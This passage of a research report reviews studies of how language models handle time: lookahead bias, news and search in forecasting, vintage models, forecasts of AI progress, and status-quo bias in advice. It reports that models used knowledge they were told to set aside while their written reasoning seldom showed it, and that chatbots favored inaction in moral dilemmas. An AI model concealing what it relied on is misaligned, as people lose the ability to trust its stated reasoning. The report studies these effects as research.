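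Each prompt gave the US Federal Reserve's interest rate and the latest figures for growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast of one of the three a year later. One version had the true date, such as May 15, 2005, and the other had the same figures but was dated February 15, 2030. Both included an instruction to ignore all information from after a certain day, except the figures provided. In the first test that day was three years before the true date, and in the second it was the true date. A model that used only the figures and general economics should give the same forecasts for both versions.

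Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. They used Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answer without extended reasoning. Each model failed both tests on all three quantities. The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008, for example, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. With the true date, the models usually treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower values for all three than with the 2030 date. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. The figures for May 2021 were similar, but with the true date the models forecast stronger growth because they recognized the recovery from the pandemic.

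Kimi-K2 often cited events it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1 sometimes argued plausibly for a recession from the figures alone. It weighed the same figures differently in the 2030 version, and only that difference suggested that it was using hidden knowledge.

A date within the training data therefore prompts models to recall what they learned. Dates after the cutoff had much less effect. Eliseev and Seleznev gave the models figures from five past dates, allowed them to use knowledge up to August 2025, and varied the stated date up to 2035. Most forecasts changed far less than they had when the stated date moved from the true date to 2030, although Qwen3's growth forecasts sometimes varied with the month.

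A good forecaster would also have given similar answers for 2028 and 2035, because the prompts presented the figures as current on the stated date and so left no gap to allow for. The similar answers therefore don't show that the models ignored elapsed time. To test whether a model allows for elapsed time, a researcher would have to leave a gap between its latest information and the stated date.

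Failing the tests does not prove bias either. In the first test, a model might have mistaken the date of the forecast for the limit on its knowledge. The second test avoids that confusion because the two dates are the same, but it cannot separate lookahead bias from context bias.

### Asking a model to forget

If stating a date could fully reset what a model treats as the present, it should also be able to move that present backward. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues told models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between questions from before and after the models' cutoffs.

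It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that events with heavy news coverage are harder for models to set aside.

The models' written reasoning seldom revealed the problem. When models trained for extended reasoning had to explain their forecasts, 98.8% of the explanations the researchers checked mentioned nothing from after the permitted date. Yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, at 0.097 Brier points compared with 0.067.

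One of the exceptions came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not in the extended-reasoning group. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, it answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which a forecaster could not have known at the start of that year. It was also asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025, which was after its cutoff. It reasoned that about one country signed per month, which implies a 63% chance of at least one signing in a given month, and answered 67%. No country signed, but a single miss does not make 67% a bad forecast. The model could evidently apply a base rate when it did not know the answer.

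Both experiments suggest that a date or a time limit in the prompt changes how a model uses its knowledge, without adding or removing any.

### Adding news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested news separately from the date. They took 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice. Both prompts gave the question's creation date, and the second also included up to ten news excerpts from before that date. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

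| Subject | Without news | With news | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Across all six subjects, average accuracy fell from about 64% to 62%, so the news did not help overall. The differences between subjects are uncertain because a single question changes a model's accuracy in a subject by four percentage points. The gain in finance, for example, is three more correct answers per model.

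The study's Brier scores do not help settle the matter, because at least one looks wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its yes-or-no answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The researchers may sometimes have treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes".

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news led models to make wrong forecasts. In *definition drift*, news changes how a model interprets the question. Without news, one model was asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March, interpreted MATS as an academic program, and correctly answered yes. When given news excerpts, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it answered no.

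*Rumour overweighting* means treating speculation as settled policy. Karkar and Chopra's example is a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. They write that headlines about possible increases changed the answer from no to yes, but in the full responses in their appendix the answer is no both times, and the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%. Some of that rise was reasonable, because the news excerpts reported tariffs of up to 145%, while the model without news had treated anything near 150% as an extreme step.

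*Recency bias* means giving the latest news too much weight compared with longer history. One question asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American stocks, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model gave this a 34% chance. Given news that the index had returned to 6,000 and that analysts had raised their targets, it gave 54%. The index finished below 6,050. We can't tell from one outcome that 54% was too high, so this case is only an illustration of the bias.

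A model that forecasts as if the world stopped at its cutoff gives new information too little weight. Supplying news can replace this error with recency bias, in which the model gives new information too much weight. A developer who checks only whether the forecast moved would count that as a success.

### Letting the model search

Ten excerpts chosen by a fixed procedure are a weak way to give a model news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that the method of searching matters. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, scored 0.123 on ForecastBench questions without search. A fixed set of three queries to the weaker of two search services lowered the score only to 0.122. Letting the model choose its own queries and follow up on the results, with the better service and a collection of news, brought it down to 0.114.

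Market prices can hide the benefit of search because they already reflect the news. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.116 with neither price nor search, 0.103 with only the price and 0.085 with only search (lower is better). The price alone therefore gave about 42% of the improvement that search alone gave. Alur and colleagues think that some earlier studies found no benefit from news because they included prices in the prompt and used crude search methods.

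Search helped much more on live markets, where no result could reveal the outcome. On 64 markets that closed by August 26, 2025, within 11 days of the first forecasts, the system scored 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it. Without search it did worse than always answering 50%, so it was confidently wrong on many questions. These markets may have been unusually hard for a model without news. A market on whether something will happen by a deadline can close as soon as it happens, so those that closed quickly may have included many recent changes.

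Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tracked the value of search over time. They had ten models forecast 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, at five points in each market's life. The models never saw the price, and the search tool returned only pages from before the date of the forecast. The researchers used a skill score:

Skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

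A model whose Brier score equals the market's gets a skill score of 0, and one whose Brier score is twice the market's gets −1. The table shows how much search raised the skill score on average across the ten models.

| Point in the market's life | Average gain from search | Models that did worse with search |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.06 | 3 |
| One quarter | +0.20 | 1 |
| Halfway | +0.23 | 1 |
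| Three quarters | +0.34 | 1 |
| Just before closing | +1.18 | 0 |

Search improved every model's overall score, and the benefit grew as the outcome approached. Part of that growth comes from the scoring formula, because markets become more accurate near the end and the same improvement in a model's Brier score then counts for more. Some markets had also been open for as long as 11 months, so a few early forecasts may date from before a model's cutoff, when news would have helped less.

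Even with search, all ten models were far behind the market just before it closed, with skill scores from −0.73 to −1.74. Four of them had beaten it just after it opened. Fresh news recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the models still did worse than traders who were following events continuously.

As in Karkar and Chopra's study, the benefit depended on the subject. Search helped all ten models on sports and on economic statistics, where the average gain was 0.96. It hurt six models on science and technology and seven on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search (−0.005) but fell to −0.484 with it. The researchers suggest that useful political information is harder to find on the public web, but they did not test this. They also gave no margins of error, and each subject had only 30 markets.

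### Asking what has changed

None of these experiments tests the third repair on its own. Karkar and Chopra asked for reasons why the answer might be yes or no, but not for changes since the model's cutoff. The Metaculus instructions described earlier cover the period after today, but a model without news also has to account for the period between its cutoff and today.

A direct test would give a model the date but no news, and compare its forecasts with and without a request to list what has probably changed since its cutoff. If the request raised the model's estimate of the chance that the office-holder has left from near zero to about 42%, the model had the necessary information but did not use it without the request. If the date alone produced 42%, the request would be unnecessary. The test would also need many questions about things that had not changed, because the request might make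 the model predict more change everywhere.

The third repair could matter even for models that can search. In *TimeSeek* and *AIA Forecaster*, the model decides what to look up. If it treats outdated information about who holds an office as current, it could skip the search that would correct the error.

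## Do models expect breaks with the past?

A model can learn from news reports about changes that have already happened, but not about future ones. To test whether models give future breaks enough weight, researchers need cases in which a large break followed the training cutoff. They can create wars and collapses as needed in the simulated games described earlier. They can also use the decades after 1930 to test models trained only on earlier text, and the recent progress of AI to test models whose training data ended before it.

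### A model with a 1930 cutoff

A historical-text model, or vintage language model, learns only from text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

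As an early measure of how well talkie anticipates the future, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature, and calculated how surprising each one was to the model. The measure, bits per byte, is a close relative of perplexity:

Bits per byte = −(Σ ln pᵢ) / (B × ln 2)

As before, pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. B is the length of the description in bytes, about one byte per letter or space. Average surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

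Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated 1700 to 2025, and included a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff of each model trained on historical text and stayed higher afterward. For Llama, it was nearly flat and fell slightly for recent events, so the rise is not simply due to later events having wording that is harder to predict.

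The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked directly about the future, described a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and steamships connect London and New York in ten days. Europe had about half that many people in 1930 and has about 745 million today, so the population forecast overestimates growth. The ten-day crossing was out of date even at the model's cutoff, since the fastest liners of 1930 took about five days. Older training text may have outweighed newer text, as it seems to have done in Llama 2.

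When asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and said conflict might break out between China and Japan. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Because the answer gives no probability, it doesn't show how likely the model rated a break with the past. A forecaster who put the chance of a world war at 5% or at 45% could also have said no.

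### Why surprise at a text is not a forecast

Bits per byte measures the probability a model gives to the exact text describing an event, so a high score does not mean that the model gave the event itself a low probability. A 100-byte description that scores 1.5 bits per byte has a probability of 2^−150. This probability is tiny because a writer could describe the same event in countless other ways, and because the description contains names and details that no forecaster could supply. A model could give a war in Europe a 90% probability and still give a very low probability to the sentence announcing it.

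The test's wording also presupposes that each event happened. Luo and colleagues introduced each description with "What do you think about the following event" and scored the description together with a phrase giving its year. A model with a 1913 cutoff was trained on few sentences that place a past event in 1987, so the year adds surprise whatever the event was.

Modern wording also puts old models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took questions from a test of everyday common sense, removed those that needed modern knowledge, and had a language model rewrite some of the rest in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. An old model would therefore be at a disadvantage on a description in modern English even if it had good expectations about the future. This might also explain the plateau,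 because the effect of unfamiliar names and style could stop growing once nearly every description is modern, even though the world kept changing after 1930.

Leakage can distort the results in the opposite direction. Old books sometimes carry later introductions or footnotes, and library records sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This would lower its surprise at events of the 1930s and 1940s, which may be one reason the rise is clearest in the 1950s. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the archive had dated by the first year of the series.

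Leaks seem rare by another test. When Luo and colleagues asked the historical-text models to explain events from after their cutoffs, at most 0.9% of the answers showed real knowledge of the event. But the models also failed to explain most events from before their cutoffs. Under a stricter standard that also required the right year, the best version of talkie explained 34.5% of these earlier events, and the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2%.

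That weakness makes any failure to foresee a break hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood only halved the gap. Badly scanned pages probably account for some of the rest. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A poor forecast from talkie could therefore reflect a small model and poor scans rather than an assumption that the world stays the same. Models trained to successive cutoffs on otherwise similar text would make it easier to distinguish these explanations.

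### How well people have forecast AI

Progress in AI has produced large changes after the cutoffs of far more capable models, and human forecasts of some of these changes are available for comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

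These forecasters also overestimated some kinds of change. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both. Over the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat either a no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend.

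A later group's forecasts about AI were more accurate. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would stand a year later, and Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
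| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were too high for one measure, nearly right for two and too low for three. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model raised the first two starting values to 71.7% and 24%, which helped respondents who answered later. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from a corrected starting value of $6.4 billion. The group was also unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

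Specialists have also overestimated AI progress. When Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, launched in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3%. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the test's creators thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but the record in mid-February 2026 was 48.4%.

Extending a trend can work well when the trend covers many tests at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on one scale of capability and calculated that a trend forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low. Yet every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a new type that works through a problem in writing before it answers. So a break in how developers build models can leave the overall trend almost intact.

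### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores on a single benchmark can change much more abruptly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), but the leading models at the time scored under 1%. The table shows how OpenAI's models have scored since then.

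| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first score comes from ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the second from The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores and explains the setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100%, along with scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

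The change of setup accounts for some of the jump to 100%, but on the standard setup, the score of OpenAI's best model still rose by 55 points within weeks. Assuming that the trend would persist would have helped little in August. A forecaster who expected the next model to gain as many points as GPT-5.6 Sol had gained over GPT-5.5 would have predicted 15%, and one who expected the score to grow by the same factor as before would have predicted 141%, which is impossible.

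ARC Prize wrongly expected that even models able to solve the games would need many more moves than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

### What models predict about AI

ARC-AGI-3 shows how sudden a break can be, but there seems to be no record of what models would have predicted for it in March. Direct evidence on models' forecasts of AI is scarce. The most substantial source is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, whose before-and-after comparison was described earlier in this report. It covers 4,760 scientific advances, 1,141 of them in AI, and in part of it models predict the month when an advance will become public.

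All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. For advances after each model's cutoff, the median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 6.5 months. Mistaking the cutoff for the present cannot explain this, because a model that counted from its cutoff instead of from today would give earlier dates. The error looks more like level persistence.

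However, the choice of questions could produce much of the same pattern, because the study includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in any of the 24 months after a model's cutoff, and a well-informed model predicts month 12. If the test keeps only advances from the first seven months, the model's prediction will always be too late, by eight months on average. GPT-5.4, which has an August 2025 cutoff, had a window of about seven months and an average error of 9.5 months.

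The models predicted the dates of advances more accurately in AI than in other sciences. The study scores each answer as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a perfect answer scores 1. The models averaged 0.46 on AI and 0.19 on chemistry. On 100 AI advances, people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54 when given the same background material. Those scores are roughly equivalent to missing every date by four months and six months, respectively. However, the people answered after many of the advances had happened, and may have remembered some even though they were told to skip any they recognized.

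A few of the study's questions were about events that had not yet happened. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that level in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. This is only one question, and the researchers chose to highlight it after they knew the outcome.

The models also predicted the record score on Humanity's Last Exam, which stood at 56.8% without tools such as web search. They expected it to rise by 5 to 17 percentage points over the next 18 months, to October 2027, whereas it had risen by 40 points in the 13 months after the exam's launch. None of the forecasts implied a jump, though slower gains are reasonable as scores approach the maximum. Some forecasts were also inconsistent. For example, DeepSeek R1 predicted 64% for April 2027 and 62% for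 the following October, although a record cannot fall.

These forecasts may not have been too cautious. The record with tools was 64.7% in April, and the models predicted 68% to 75% by October. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* gives 65.0% as the best score in a comparison of leading models from September. If that comparison used similar conditions, the forecasts probably overestimated progress.

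Predicting which AI systems will do better than others is easier. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), language models correctly ordered 77% to 80% of pairs of systems by their scores on a benchmark. They were less accurate for systems released after their training cutoff, but still more accurate than a ranking by release date. A statistical model that used only features of the systems' names lost about as much accuracy on the newer systems, so those systems were harder to rank for reasons other than the cutoff.

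### How long agents expect to take

Models also make forecasts about AI when they estimate how long their own work will take. Most writing about how long tasks take describes people, so a model that applied human completion times to itself would fail to account for a recent change, the arrival of AI systems that work much faster.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, compared models' time estimates with the actual times for 68 short tasks, such as writing a small program, that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models gave estimates that were too low and had no clear relation to the actual times.

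In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer agents for estimates on 222 tasks, many of them much longer, and timed the agents in separate runs.

| Agent | Median estimate | Median actual time | Estimates that were too high | Average ratio of estimate to actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 |
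| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 |

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long a skilled professional would need. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times longer than its estimates for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times longer. The models were therefore not simply repeating human durations. They expected to be faster than people, though Sol, at least, underestimated by how much. The remaining error could come from human durations in the training data or from a lack of information, since a model's speed depends on its hardware and on how busy the servers are, and the prompt gives no information about either.

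## Status-quo bias in advice and plans

People ask language models for advice as well as forecasts. Status-quo bias is a preference for the existing state of affairs, whether or not it is the better option. It differs from level persistence, which is a prediction that the existing state will last, but either can lead an adviser to recommend against change.

Suppose a company's plan depends on a subsidy that the office-holder in the earlier example supports. Over the next 18 months, the plan will earn 100 if the office-holder stays and 40 if they leave. An alternative plan will earn 80 either way, and switching is free. With a 42% chance of departure, the current plan's expected earnings are 100 − 0.42 × 60, or about 75, so the company should switch. An adviser with complete level persistence puts the chance of departure at 0%, values the current plan at 100 and recommends keeping it. An adviser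 with status-quo bias may accept the 42% but still recommend keeping the plan, because switching gains only about 5 and the adviser requires a gain of at least 10 before supporting any change.

Correcting the probability estimate would change the first adviser's recommendation but not the second's. If the company had already adopted the alternative, the first adviser would tell it to switch to the subsidized plan, while the second would tell it to keep the alternative. Experiments on status-quo bias therefore vary which option is already in place and keep everything else the same.

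The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested for status-quo bias in 1988 with 486 students. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they found a strong bias in choices about budgets, investments and jobs. Horton, Filippas and Manning, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised 2026), gave the budget task to five language models. The models chose among four allocations with different shares for car safety, and the researchers varied which one was presented as current. Because a model does not remember earlier conversations, the researchers could give it every version without revealing the manipulation. All five models favored the current allocation, GPT-4o less than the others.

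### Existing and new policies

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for the same bias in advice that affects the climate. They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and put each to at least six of 11 models, for 54,888 prompts in all.

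The controlled part of the study in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) used policy questions. In one, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the rule. When the pause was already the policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

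The researchers built 24 dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each dilemma with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once with a new plan and once with an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses in total, which another AI model labelled "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear". One of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

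The chatbots recommended proceeding with about 70% of existing plans but only 34% of new ones. So in at least 36% of the matched pairs, a chatbot supported a plan when it already existed but not when it was a new proposal. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to proceed (the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of any other answer) were on average 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from comparing responses to the same dilemma, because pooling dilemmas of differing difficulty pulls an odds ratio toward 1.

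The percentages also suggest how large a loss the chatbots would accept to keep a policy. Suppose a chatbot accepts any plan whose loss is below some limit. The trade-offs are spread evenly from 1% to 100%, so if it accepts 34% of new plans and 70% of existing ones, its limits are about 34% and 70% respectively. It would therefore accept about twice as large a loss to keep a policy as to introduce it.

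People show a similar bias. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy by Changing the Process* (2023) describes an Irish experiment in which a large representative sample rated a town layout that favored walking and cycling over driving. Participants who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference in description affected ratings more than whether the participant was a cyclist or a regular driver.

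The everyday questions gave weaker evidence of status-quo bias. The researchers saw no strong sign of it in the chatbots' recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in their heating recommendations, 21% of which were heat pumps. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. Such a user may have a charger at home, which is a good reason to buy another electric car.

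The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. A chatbot that always recommended the most common type of car would produce this gap between recommendations and sales in Canada, but not in Norway, where electric cars dominate sales. Outdated information about a growing market could explain the gap in both countries, even if the chatbots had no preference for the status quo.

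### Inaction in moral dilemmas

*CogBias* (2026) defines omission bias as the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. It often has the same effect as status-quo bias, because keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing. The two biases lead to different choices when keeping things as they are requires action, as with a permit that expires unless its holder renews it.

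*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did. This preference did not extend to nine other problems that set self-interest against the common good, where the models were more altruistic than people and more often endorsed actions such as donating money.

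In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" in one version meant the same as "no" in another. Most models tended to answer "no" in both versions, so their advice changed with the wording. People did not show this bias. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in models' answers to everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Researchers in the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). One had only been pretrained, one had also been fine-tuned as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, had instead been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no", so pretraining on old text is not enough to produce them. Post-training also determined whether versions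 of Gemini 3 Flash disputed the date.

A habit of answering "no" could explain part of the result on climate policy. In the turbine example, "no" preserves the status quo whether the question is about introducing the pause or repealing it. A researcher could separate this habit from status-quo bias by also asking whether to keep the existing policy, so that "no" would mean change.

### When caution is good advice

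Favoring what exists is sometimes reasonable. *Status Quo Bias in Users Information Systems (IS) Adoption and Continuance Intentions* (2022) points out that established rules and habits may be imperfect, but changing them takes time, money and effort. A government that already makes turbines pause has written the rule and been through the political argument over it, and repealing the rule would start another. An adviser could therefore recommend keeping the rule in one country and not introducing it in another without contradicting themselves.

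An existing choice is also evidence about which option is better, especially for an adviser who knows little about the situation. Suppose two options look equally good to a chatbot, but the user knew more and had a 70% chance of picking the better one. The user's choice is then 70% likely to be better, so the chatbot should favor whichever option the user picked. An experimenter who saw only that the chatbot's answer changed with the user's choice might conclude that it was biased toward the status quo.

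This evidence weakens with time. If there is a 42% chance that conditions have changed so much that the user's original choice is no longer evidence of which option is better, the 70% falls to 0.58 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.50, or about 62%. A chatbot that ignores elapsed time would give the old choice too much weight, even if it has no bias toward the status quo.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mathematical argument for caution. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses whether to take a risk, and learns about its danger only by taking it. Under the optimal rule, the decision-maker may experiment for a while but never takes the risk again after first avoiding it, because no new evidence arrives to change the decision. The drawback is that the decision-maker would not find out if the danger later fell.

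Wynes told the University of Waterloo that favoring the status quo might be very good in areas such as proven medical advice, but that climate policy needs change. He suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for something new.

In the policy dilemmas, favoring an existing policy could be reasonable, because repealing it could have downsides and its existence could be evidence in its favor. But if the chatbots really tolerate twice the loss to keep a policy, these defences would have to justify a large preference. They cannot justify the bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, because rewording a question doesn't change the downsides of acting or what the adviser knows.

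### Removing the reasons to stay

Neither defence applies to one experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). The paper mainly tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces various biases. Its status-quo bias experiment used 32 everyday decisions about matters such as software settings, insurance add-ons and subscriptions. For each decision, a model gave the probability that a particular option was better for the person deciding.

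In some versions, the prompt said that one option was the status quo, that this label had been assigned at random, and that switching would cost nothing. Jhang moved the label to the other option and measured how much the probability changed. A random label carries no information about which option is better, so a sensible adviser should ignore it. Other versions tested a randomly preselected default, or a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances.

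The experiment covered six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of its formal tests confirmed an effect of the status-quo label or the default, and several of the average effects were small. The adviser's recommendation, which gave the models a good reason to prefer an option, did move the probability by more than five percentage points in every configuration.

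The label may still have had a small effect that 32 decisions were too few to detect. The models also judged which option was better instead of recommending what to do. An adviser could think the new option is probably better and still tell the user to wait.

Earlier evidence is mixed even on the direction of the bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using two versions of each management decision that differed in a carefully chosen way. According to Jhang, the models in that study preferred change on average.

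The models in these studies favored existing policies when their existence could be a reason to keep them, and showed no confirmed bias when the prompt ruled out such reasons. That fits the defence of caution, but the studies also used different models, questions and answer formats. A more direct test would repeat the climate dilemmas and state that repealing or introducing the policy costs nothing and that a lottery decided whether it was already in force. If the gap between 70% and 34% remained, neither defence could explain it.

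### Plans built on old software

An assistant can also give conservative advice because its knowledge of the available options is outdated. This is a particular risk in programming. Programs use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, through named functions that form an API (application programming interface). When a library's developers deprecate a function, they advise programmers to stop using it, often because they have written a replacement and plan to remove the old one.

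*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested language models on code completion and found that all of them had problems with deprecated functions. The problems depended on the surrounding code and on how the library had changed. The study also proposed two simple ways to reduce the use of deprecated functions.

Both influences fit the earlier evidence on facts. As with old web pages, there is more old code than text about a recent replacement, and surrounding code written for an old version can influence a model in the same way as an outdated passage in the prompt.

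A deprecated function is sometimes the right choice. A project may run an older version of the library that lacks the replacement, and updating the library could break other code. A count of deprecated functions therefore overstates the errors unless the researcher knows which version each project uses. In a new project, the assistant has no existing code to match or break, so choosing a deprecated function is harder to justify.

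Even a low error rate can affect most plans, because a plan contains many choices. If an assistant chose an outdated function 5% of the time, independently for each choice, a program with 20 such choices would have a 64% chance of containing at least one outdated function. The program might work at first, because deprecated functions often remain available for a while, but fail when the library's developers remove them.

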